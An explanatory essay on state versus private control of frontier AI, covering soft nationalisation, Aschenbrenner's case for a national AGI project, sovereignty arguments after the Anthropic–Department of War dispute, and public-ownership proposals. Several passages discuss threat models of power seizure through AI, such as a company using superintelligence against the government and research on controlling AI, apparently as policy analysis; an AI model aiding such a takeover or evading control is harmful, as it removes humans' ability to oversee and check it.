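# Who should control advanced AI: nationalisation, military control and private development

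## What does it mean for a state to control AI development?

Private companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, the companies and critics of both disagree over whether firms that answer to shareholders should keep deciding what to build and when to release it, or whether a state should take over some or all of those decisions. Proposals range from a duty to notify an official agency of large projects to outright seizure. People call many of these proposals "nationalisation", which causes confusion because most would leave the companies in private hands.

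Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and AI companies are the private firms that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training means running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips while software adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model's output improves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some companies publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Compute is the chips and processing power needed to train and run AI.

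Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Neither term has an agreed test. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines AGI more strictly, as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. A company's AI could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one.

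### Who builds frontier AI, and who pays

Industry produced over 90 per cent of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *2026 AI Index Report*. Universities and governments made very few. The United States produced 59 notable models that year and China produced 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* chapter.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, announced on 20 November 2026 that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion, which it needs mostly for compute. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.29 billion, and its commitments to buy or lease compute at more than $70 billion over the following twelve months and more than $450 billion by 2030.

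Much of the capital comes from the companies' own suppliers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment in February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Some of the capital also comes from Gulf states. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that a syndicate from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's autumn funding round. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that the Saudi company Humain became a significant minority shareholder in Elon Musk's xAI by investing $3 billion.

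One reason AI might concern the state more than the car industry does is what the technology may become. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare the arrival of AI that beats people at most cognitive tasks to the Industrial Revolution, but they worry more about later systems that surpass humanity in every activity of strategic importance. They expect governments to step in as AI becomes important to armies and economies. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier development. Other researchers dispute their view that such systems may be only years away.

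But the question does not depend on that forecast. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Mythos, from general release because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it only to chosen companies and organisations. This already raises the question of who should decide who gets a product that is too dangerous to sell openly.

### Ownership, authority and number

Arguments about state control tend to confuse three questions: who owns the developers; who decides what they train, release and let people use; and how many developers there are. Any answer to one question can be combined with any answer to the others.

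| Arrangement | Owner | Who decides on training, release and use | Number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private monopoly | Shareholders | The company's managers | One |
| Rival state laboratories | The state | Each laboratory's director, under ministers | Several |
| Many firms under one regulator | Shareholders | The firms, subject to the regulator's veto | Many |
| Joint public-private project | Companies and the state | A joint board | One |

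Investors often own part of a company without having authority over it. When Anthropic listed its shares, Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of stock in a separate sale. That class of stock generally carries no votes, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). A government could hold shares on the same terms. It would receive its part of the profits but have no more say over the next model than someone who owned no shares.

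The number of developers is a separate issue from state control. When there are many, each has reason to put speed before safety for fear of losing to the others, a pressure known as race dynamics. Having only one developer may lead to power concentration, in which a few people hold political, military or economic power. Centralisation means gathering frontier development into one project or very few. A government can bring this about, but so can a private firm that outgrows its rivals. Decentralisation means spreading development and control across many independent developers and users.

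The choice between public and private control of AI leaves much undecided, including how centralised that control will be. Three futures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described to his staff in the autumn of 2026 illustrate this, according to Inc. Russia, which relayed a report in The Information. In the first, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency audits developers and tracks their use of compute. In the second, the large laboratories merge into or work under a single body that supplies models to member countries. Altman named this plan after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had spoken of an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third, one developer earns so much from its self-improving AI that it stops letting anyone else have compute. This outcome would be fully private, yet more centralised than most plans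 for nationalisation.

### The ladder of control

A government can take many intermediate steps between leaving a company alone and taking it over. Suppose a company called Tamarind, owned by private shareholders, trains a new frontier model every few months and forbids its customers from using its models for certain purposes, such as mass surveillance. With no state involvement, its managers make every decision. The table shows each step separately, although a government can use several at once.

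| Rung | Who owns Tamarind | Who approves training | Who approves release | Who sets limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Shareholders | Tamarind, which informs the state | Tamarind | Tamarind |
| Pre-release testing | Shareholders | Tamarind | Tamarind, after official tests | Tamarind |
| Licensing | Shareholders | The regulator, above a set size | The regulator | Tamarind, within its licence |
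| Priority contracts | Shareholders | Tamarind, with state orders first in the queue | Tamarind for the public, the state for its own orders | Tamarind for the public; open to dispute for the state |
| Equity stake | Shareholders and the state | Tamarind's board, subject to any state vote or veto | The same board | The same board |
| Merged project | Companies and one or more states | A joint board | The joint board | The joint board, under terms the states agree |
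| Seizure | The state | The state | The state | The state |

Reporting requirements give officials information but leave all decisions about development with the companies. A 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of plans to train any model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and to share the results of safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order did not require companies to run any particular test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

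Testing becomes licensing when someone outside the company can block a release. Two company proposals, published eight days apart in 2026, differ on this point. OpenAI's plan gives its evaluator no power to block a release, even if the model fails, while Anthropic's copies aircraft regulation and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes.

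Even if the state can veto release, thieves could steal the weights before Tamarind releases anything, or its own staff could misuse the model internally. Licences that require official approval before any training run above a certain size are meant to address these risks earlier.

A state can use priority contracts to control AI development through supply. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president prioritise defence contracts and direct some production. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use it to claim so much compute for a government project that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. Tamarind would still belong to its shareholders but would lack the compute to train one. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

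Disputes over limits on use also arise at this level of state control. Anthropic supplied Claude for classified work but ruled out its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, it clashed with the Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025) over whether a supplier may impose such terms.

Each rung gives the state more authority than the one below, except for equity, where the state's authority depends on the type of share. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim reports two proposals for public shareholding: non-voting shares that pass AI profits on to citizens, and golden shares that let a government veto decisions when public safety is at stake. However many non-voting shares the state held, they would give it less control over Tamarind than a licence would. With a golden share, which might cost almost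 nothing, the state could block a release.

A merged project is the first rung designed to reduce the number of developers, since Tamarind would stop competing with the other firms that joined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which the United States leads a partnership of allied governments and companies. The paper predicts that this would be more secure than a company but less secure than a purely national project, which could impose the strictest checks on staff, buildings and networks.

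Even seizure does not settle who within the state controls AI development. In the government-run project that Hastings-Woodhouse sketches, a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of each new model. A project that answered to the president alone, or to a general, would also belong in the bottom row of the table, but it would be a very different institution.

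### Soft nationalisation

Cheng and Katzke (2024), of the research group Convergence Analysis, gave the middle of this range its usual name, soft nationalisation. They define it as a government's growing use of "policy levers" to direct an industry that stays largely or wholly in private hands. In total nationalisation, the more familiar kind, a government takes full ownership and control. They list thirteen sets of levers, covering management, operations, security and finance, and order the options within each set from mild to severe. The options for oversight, for example, range from obtaining data on a company's activities to stationing officials permanently inside it.

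The argument is a prediction and explicitly not a recommendation. American companies lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of power, and Washington has for decades treated military and technological superiority as a top priority. It will therefore use whichever controls its security seems to require, starting with those that are easiest to impose.

Cheng and Katzke wrote partly against Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had forecast that the US government would gather frontier AI into a national AI project, a single government-led effort to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. They think this is unlikely for several reasons. By 2024, AI already had a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, far more than nuclear research had. Google, Microsoft and Meta had built their long-term strategies around their AI work, so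 taking it away would wreck business plans and share prices and start a huge legal fight. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. Finally, the government could probably use the levers to get what it wanted without a national project.

The argument depends mostly on that last reason. The others describe drawbacks, and one early critic of the essay objected that a government truly frightened of superintelligence would accept them. Cheng and Katzke answered that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that Washington wants only certain kinds of control, for instance over cyber operations, weapons and Chinese access. They also expected official alarm to build over two to five years, during which the government would try the softer measures. This is persuasive about what the government would do first, but less persuasive about what it would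 do eventually. Cheng and Katzke conceded that whether the state goes further will probably depend on whether those measures work.

Their scenarios also leave out the hard case, a full takeover of a very large AI company. Only one of the three invented scenarios ends in a full takeover, and the firm is a biotechnology startup whose AI can design viruses. Buying out a startup would cost far less than buying Anthropic, which was valued at roughly $1.5 trillion in its share sale.

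The label can also be too broad. Another reader pointed out that government contracts and routine monitoring hardly count as nationalisation, and the authors agreed. Drug companies, for example, report side effects to regulators, but that doesn't make them nationalised. The term is more useful if it covers only cases where the state gains a say in what a company builds, releases or permits.

Paul Triolo starts from a similar position in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, June 2026). He thinks the word "nationalisation" hides the real issue, which is who holds a model, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decision. He calls formal seizure "only the outer edge of a broader continuum". He expects Washington to move from visibility to conditional permission and then to operational integration, with classified development and government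 claims on computing capacity. He thinks the government would seriously consider an outright takeover only if those stages disappointed it or a crisis struck.

Triolo also considers cloud providers, which the Tamarind table leaves out. AI companies train and run their models in data centres that often belong to a few of these providers. A provider that can warn officials or cut off service has some authority over a model's release, even though it is neither the developer nor the state.

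China is Triolo's best example of control without ownership. Beijing can require companies to register their models, steer compute and public purchasing towards favoured projects, and issue administrative guidance, so it has little need to take companies over. Triolo calls this "state steering", and says a private laboratory can be made to serve as a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door". He thinks China is further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts suppose, but closer than the United States to running its AI companies in practice. Beijing holds back partly because a laboratory under direct state command might lose its best engineers, and privileged access to state compute would not make up for their loss.

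## Why do some argue that national security rules out private control?

Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that the gentler forms of state control would be enough for superintelligence. OpenAI fired him from its research staff in 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on how fast he expected AI to advance. In the essay on government, *IV. The Project*, he argues that the United States cannot leave superintelligence to private companies and will end up building it through a national AI project. He does not set his reasoning out in steps, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

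1. Superintelligence will be a decisive military technology. A lead of a few months could settle a war, and by the early 2030s the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete.
2. Private companies cannot keep it from foreign spies. Only the state can vet and watch the researchers closely enough, or guard the data centres well enough, to stop Chinese intelligence.
3. A chief executive should not command such power. Democracies put elected governments in charge of the armed forces, and superintelligence will at first be the strongest weapon there is.
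4. Competition will push companies past safety. Some may want to slow down, but others will race ahead.
5. Regulation is too slow for a rapid takeoff, meaning a quick jump from AGI to superintelligence.

Conclusion: the government must direct the development of superintelligence itself.

Aschenbrenner's premise about chief executives concerns the checks on their power as well as their personalities. He imagines a company whose AI has replaced most of its staff, leaving hardly anyone who could refuse an order to use the AI against the government. Courts, constitutions and officers who disobey illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. But he says the special arrangements by which AI companies promised to restrain themselves collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within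 a week.

Aschenbrenner's doubts about regulation come from how he imagines the takeoff. In his scenario, safety measurements on the latest model look ambiguous, and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks handling this would be more like fighting a war than writing safety standards, and that only a government has a suitable chain of command, but he isn't confident that a government would do it well.

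The project he has in mind need not be nationalisation in the strict sense. He suggests that AI companies might deal with the military as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or join the big cloud providers and the government in a joint venture, with Congress paying trillions for chips and power. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies would go back to developing civilian products privately.

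### A prediction and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the state will step in, whether or not it should. But his premises are mostly reasons why it *should*. They support his prediction only if officials also see the danger in time and respond by taking charge of development.

He relies on two precedents for this. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income to deal with Covid. In 1941 American officials ignored a British report on the atomic bomb for months before launching a full-scale effort that December. Both cases show that a government can act late and then on a huge scale. The Covid case is weaker evidence for a government takeover, since Washington bought its vaccines from drug companies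 without nationalising them.

If a government project is inevitable, Aschenbrenner argues, it should start early, because officials will need a couple of years to tighten security and build a working organisation. This is sensible advice if the project is inevitable, but if it is only possible, preparing for it may bring it about, so its advocates would have to show that the project is a good idea.

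He has money at stake too. After leaving OpenAI he founded a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which invests in companies he expects to gain from AI's growth. If Congress spent trillions on chips and power, the firms that supply them would presumably do well. His confident forecasts about the pace of AI are therefore not disinterested, though this doesn't refute anything he says about spies or chief executives.

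### The argument from sovereignty

In March 2026, the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War prompted the argument that elected governments, not vendors, should decide how their countries use force. This argument does not depend on claims about espionage or slow regulators.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made this case in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ruled out two military uses of Claude. Thompson quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who objected on democratic grounds that voters can dismiss a president but not a supplier. Thompson agrees, but calls his own argument "more basic and brutal". It starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI matters that much, a company that controls it and dictates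 terms to the military is building a power that could rival the state. In his view, the United States then has two choices: Anthropic leaves the final say over military use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

Noah Smith, an economics writer and a friend of Amodei's, took the argument further in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state can make and enforce laws only while no private group can defeat it. This is why an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear bomb. AI executives expect their models to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons. In Smith's view, if one company controlled a superintelligence, its chief executive would in effect rule the world, and if several companies did, their chief executives would rule as warlords. No state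 would accept this, so the companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

Luckey's argument is about who should decide, and it depends on voters being able to replace the people in charge. Thompson and Smith argue mainly from what states will tolerate. Smith says his point holds for any nation-state, democratic or not, so it would explain a dictator's seizure of an AI company as well as a president's. That makes it a much stronger reason to expect state control than to welcome it.

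The argument also depends on AI that does not yet exist. Thompson concedes that current models do not rival the American military. In March 2026 the Department of War was only dealing with a supplier whose terms it disliked, and it could turn to another. Thompson also defends open-weight models, arguing that the best protection against AI is more AI. But if Washington cannot tolerate one American company with an independent source of military power, it is hard to see why it should tolerate the same power in the hands of anyone with enough computers, including foreign enemies. Smith is more consistent. He worries about a teenager using an AI agent to obtain a lethal virus, and asks why governments don't regulate such agents as weapons.

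Neither writer's conclusion requires public ownership. Anthropic could meet Thompson's demand tomorrow and still belong to its shareholders.

Futurism reported that month that Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, had also warned of nationalisation. He said Silicon Valley would bring it on itself if it took everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the armed forces. His prediction is about public anger and could come true without superintelligence. Karp was not a neutral observer, since the military uses Palantir's software and its platform was one of the ways officials used Claude.

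Altman said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better" if a government built AGI, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Futurism presented him as expecting nationalisation, but the quoted words do not support that. Because he does not expect a government takeover, he risks little as a chief executive by speaking well of one. His position is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's, since he leans towards thinking that the state should build AGI but doubts that it will.

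### Command without ownership

Aschenbrenner's own comparison with Boeing shows how the government can command a technology without owning the company that builds it. Boeing builds bombers and the air force commands them. The government can stop Boeing selling stealth aircraft to anyone else while leaving it free to sell airliners. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), the economist Russ Roberts described such contractors as private in name but so dependent on federal contracts that they have become a kind of hybrid.

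AI companies depend far less on the government than Boeing does. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, a tiny fraction of its revenue. Boeing also cannot fly a bomber after delivering it, whereas an AI company usually keeps a model's weights and can use a new model internally before any official has seen it. Rules about how the military uses a finished product would therefore do nothing to prevent the coup that Aschenbrenner fears. To prevent it, the state would need authority inside the company over who can access the weights and who must approve the most dangerous instructions. That authority would be very intrusive, but the company could still have private shareholders.

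Harris and Harris (2025), who are as alarmed as Aschenbrenner, reach a similar conclusion in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The two work at Gladstone AI and spent a year studying how a government-backed superintelligence project could succeed or fail, interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and AI company researchers. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American firms, so Beijing may sometimes know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does. Until the companies are secure, they argue, the United States has no real lead to protect, and faster American progress may help China just as much.

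Outsiders cannot check some of the most worrying claims in their report, because many of its sources are anonymous and the authors blacked out numerous passages to avoid helping attackers. Even if every claim is correct, the findings support state involvement in security much better than they support state ownership.

A government project that bought the same parts as private companies would inherit the same supply chain weaknesses. A single Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of the small controller chips that monitor servers, and Chinese factories make many of the electrical parts that data centres need. After visiting one data centre, former special forces operators concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could shut down a $2 billion facility for at least six months. One of them thought that simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. A private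 owner with good advice and an incentive could install them. The paper that describes the visit even recommends private background checks over official security clearances, because clearances take too long.

Most of the energy and security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that it could run such a project well from day to day, because AI moves too fast and officials cannot commit money and staff quickly enough. Harris and Harris propose that the Department of Energy supervise a public-private partnership in which companies do the research and officials closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

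Cost is another reason for partnership. Forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, and a secure project would cost considerably more than that each year. Harris and Harris therefore want private investors to keep paying for advances in capability, in return for profits from any models the project can safely sell. The state would pay for security, research on controlling AI, and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

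They also don't think that replacing a chief executive with an official solves the problem of command. An appointee who oversaw superintelligence for a four-year term might become more powerful than any leader in history. They want checks in place from the start, and ask how many people should have to independently approve a major decision. Aschenbrenner is right that AI companies lack such checks, but a government project would also have to build them.

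### Speed, secrecy and profit

The case for a government project is much weaker without a fast takeoff and a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner expects millions of AI systems doing AI research to make a decade of progress in a year, and he grants that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. The lead matters for safety as well as for war, because he wants a merged American project to use some of it to pause when a model looks dangerous. If China were only weeks behind, the merged project would face nearly the same pressure to hurry as the separate companies had.

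Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises, including the military importance of AI, but denies that they imply a government takeover. Modern armies need electricity, steel and computing, and governments mostly buy these from private suppliers while keeping the last few steps of making weapons secret. A rival with ample electricity still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Tabarrok expects AI to be similar, a general input that armies combine with their own secret data and tools.

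How well this works depends on how much an army has to add before a model becomes dangerous. If the additions are difficult to make, the state can guard those and leave the model alone, but if they are easy, the model itself needs guarding. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos counts against Tabarrok's argument, at least for cyber operations, because the model itself was dangerous. But Anthropic made that decision as a private firm, so the case shows a need to control access without showing that the state must own the model.

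Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, raises three problems with Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*. One is that the forecast relies on companies investing enormous sums in AGI, even though Aschenbrenner also tells them that foreign spies will target them and that their own government will take charge if they succeed. Leicht asks why anyone would pay for that. So far this has not deterred investors, who eagerly bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 after months of public talk about nationalisation. Perhaps they did not believe the talk, or expected good compensation.

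A harder problem for Aschenbrenner is when the government would become alarmed. He describes early AGI as fairly easy to manage, so it might not alarm anyone. But he also expects superintelligence within about a year of AGI, which leaves little time to organise a vast public project once officials are alarmed. As Leicht points out, the government would have to recognise the danger within a narrow period, and a failed attack or a busy news week could make it miss that period.

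Leicht also expects companies to act on the forecast of a government takeover. Executives might hold back their best models, understate what those models can do, or lobby against interference. The evidence for this is mixed. Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that some AI companies filter what they tell the government. By late 2026, however, several chief executives were drawing official attention to their companies by publicly describing the dangers of their own products and asking for regulation.

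### Property and contract

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before he left government, answers the sovereignty argument in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. He points out that military suppliers routinely limit the use of their products. A contract may forbid the use of a communications system in certain countries, or certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. Two administrations had accepted Anthropic's terms, though the second later reversed its position.

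Ball concedes to the other side that the military probably should not accept a supplier's bans on how it uses a product. He distinguishes telling the air force that a jet is unsafe above some altitude from forbidding it to fly there, and he thinks Anthropic's terms felt closer to a ban. In his interview with Roberts for the Hoover Institution, he added that if the limits mattered so much to Anthropic, it should have refused to sell until Congress wrote them into law.

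Ball objects to the punishment. The Department of War could have cancelled the contract and told its other suppliers not to accept such terms. Instead, it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for firms under the control of foreign adversaries. Ball thinks the government has shown every company that it will try to ruin them if they refuse its terms. An owner who can neither set conditions nor refuse a deal has only a weak property right, even if the state pays. Ball expects AI companies to pay more for capital as a result, and foreign customers to trust them less.

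This is a good reply to Thompson, whose two choices leave out the ordinary one of buying from someone else. It is less effective against Smith, because a company whose AI could defeat the army would be a threat whatever the procurement rules, even if it had never sold the government anything. Ball considers the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons a poor one, partly because people will use AI to learn and express themselves as well as to fight. He also warns against assuming that government control is the same as democratic control. Luckey's argument therefore needs more support than the fact that the government is elected, though this doesn't show that private control is safe.

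### The forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the question arose sooner. Chessen and Martell (2025) recount in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme in November 2024. They oppose the idea and prefer the Apollo programme as a model, because it drew on the whole of society.

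A recommendation is still a long way from a project. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that by the start of December 2026 the leading AI companies had signed only a voluntary accord, at the White House in September, promising to police themselves. Congress had passed no new law to restrain them, and there was no real enforcement. In June, President Trump had spoken of making the public partners in the AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treated this as support for partial government ownership, though a public shareholding would not amount to a project either.

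| Forecast | Date Aschenbrenner gave | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | True in at least some mathematics |
| AI earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025 or 2026 | Hard to score; it depends on whether chip and cloud sales count |
| Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 or 2027 | True, and early |
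| Fear takes hold among officials | 2026 or 2027 | Not yet true of the White House; 2027 remains |
| AI companies merge their work and the core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Has not happened; not overdue |
| AI agents widely automate software engineering and other office work | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |
| AI research accelerates explosively, then produces superintelligence | 2028 or 2029, then 2030 | Not yet due |

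He has done better on the technology than on the politics. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

He expected frightened officials to draw the companies into a national effort, but by December the companies were asking for state intervention and the White House was resisting. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei wanted Congress to let the government block training runs and releases, and to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

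Amodei's plan also tests the claim that regulation must be too slow, because its compulsory pause would slow the takeoff itself and give regulators more time to act. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, so competition had not made slowing down impossible. But Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply, which is close to Aschenbrenner's point about competition.

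Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project will be hard to score even in 2028, because he predicts that the state will get heavily involved "in one form or another". If a licensing law or a large defence contract counts, he is very likely to be right, and Cheng and Katzke predicted this kind of involvement in their account of soft nationalisation. Most of his essay suggests that he means a merged research team under government direction, and no such team existed at the start of December 2026.

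## Why do others want public ownership on democratic and economic grounds?

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants the American public to own half of each of the country's largest AI companies, for reasons that don't depend on foreign threats. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it generates should benefit humanity and not only a few executives and investors. Supporters add that taxpayers paid for the research and infrastructure behind AI.

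This is a good reason for the companies to pay something back, but a weaker reason for the public to own them. Drug companies also rely on publicly funded research, and few people think the public should therefore own half their shares. A tax or a royalty could repay the public instead. People all over the world wrote the books, articles and computer code that the companies used, but Sanders's plan would pay dividends only to people in America.

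The economic argument is that if machines do more of the work, more of the income will go to whoever owns them, and people who live on wages will fall behind unless they own part of the machines too, as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains. The strength of this argument depends on how many jobs AI replaces, and for how long. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that around 15 million Americans, more than 9 per cent of the labour force, could lose their jobs over a ten-year transition, according to Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*. But he expects the losses to be temporary, because AI will also create jobs. If he is right, displaced workers will need help for some years, which weakens the case for a permanent public share in the companies.

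Public ownership is also meant to give people power over AI, which may soon influence who gets hired, what children learn, how courts decide and what news people read. Nobody outside the companies can vote their executives out. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down as well as profit from it. These two aims call for different remedies, because a tax can share out profits without giving the state any say over the models, while a licence can give it a say without sharing out profits. Proposals for public ownership differ mainly in how much profit and how much control they would give the public.

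### Expropriation without payment

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the state to take the AI companies and pay nothing for them. He made the case in the online outlet Zeteo on 30 October 2026. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he reprinted the column three days later with a new introduction as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), whose subtitle offers the owners "$20 and bus fare". One reader had told him about the huge sums France paid to industry for its nationalisations of the 1980s, but Ackerman was not proposing payments like those.

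Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty. In his view, a few untrustworthy men control a weapon of mass destruction and are working it into the security services. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and continues to develop it. He also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission for any smaller harm. That goes too far, because a threshold for blocking a release does not by itself make lesser harms legal.

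Ackerman isn't sure whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and suggests they may be doing both. If the technology is mostly fraud, his proposal would have the state seize very little. If it is a weapon, his argument is close to Noah Smith's, that no state can tolerate a private army, and government control over the weights might be enough. He also dislikes how closely the companies work with the security services, but expropriation would hand the models to the government that runs those services.

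The method is also doubtful. Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act, but a power to direct production is very different from a power to take ownership. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution also requires just compensation for private property the government takes. Paying nothing would at least spare taxpayers from bailing out investors who overpaid. But because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, the losers would include small savers as well as billionaires.

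### Failed companies as national laboratories

Unlike Senator Sanders, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders would wait for the AI companies to fail before nationalising them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that AI companies may be useful without ever being profitable. Models are expensive to train, and newer ones replace them within months. The best models perform similarly, which keeps prices down, and open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

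If investors give up on OpenAI and Anthropic, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each company in two, with no generous payout for executives or investors. The research teams would become something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. Local or regional bodies would own the data centres and run them like water or electricity utilities, with regulated charges. Schneier and Sanders expect the resulting models to carry no advertising and to be trained only on properly licensed data. They also expect the laboratories to waste less energy on rival training runs and to aim for usefulness instead of AGI.

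The economics behind this plan also weaken the case for it. If free models are only months behind, users could switch to them when a company collapsed, so losing the research teams would matter more to the public than losing the products. Keeping the teams would mean persuading them to accept the civil service pay that Schneier and Sanders insist on. Few leading researchers would accept it today, but after a crash other companies might be unable to offer much more.

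Congress would also have to pay for the computing. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research and development portfolio at $200 billion, while Anthropic alone has committed more than $70 billion to compute over twelve months. A public laboratory could train fewer models and escape some contracts through bankruptcy, but it would still need large sums every year. No crash had come by December 2026, and Anthropic's share sale went ahead three months after the essay appeared.

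### A public option

An earlier proposal by the same two writers does not depend on a crash. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, from June 2026, calls for an "AI Public Option", meaning models that public institutions build and run in competition with private ones. The companies would stay private but would have to match the public model to win customers. Switzerland already has such a model, Apertus, which public servants and university researchers built on existing public supercomputers, using renewable energy and appropriately licensed data.

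The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, goes further in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. It wants the state to own and run some layers of AI, such as cloud computing, data and models, and to regulate the private industry like a public utility. Regulators might stop one firm from owning chips, cloud services and models together, or require a cloud provider to serve every customer on equal terms. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked on government systems, quotes the paper at length to dispute almost all of it.

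Much of the Vanderbilt paper is about accountability. It argues that agencies with their own AI experts could judge contractors' bids better and would not depend on any one supplier's politics. Its example of such dependence is Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite internet service, during the war in Ukraine. The paper also argues that it would be better if public employees, not staff with a commercial interest, discovered any unexpected dangerous abilities in a model. Lockwood asks when a major technology firm has ever withheld a critical product from the government over a political difference. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to allow two military uses of Claude comes close, though Anthropic limited the product's use and did not withdraw it.

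Lockwood is more convincing about staff and cost. The paper expresses hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he replies that no such staff exist in AI, because private firms pay the same people far more. He also thinks the government has no hope of duplicating the infrastructure behind the leading private models. The supercomputers of the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, the closest thing the country has to public AI infrastructure, already rely heavily on contractors.

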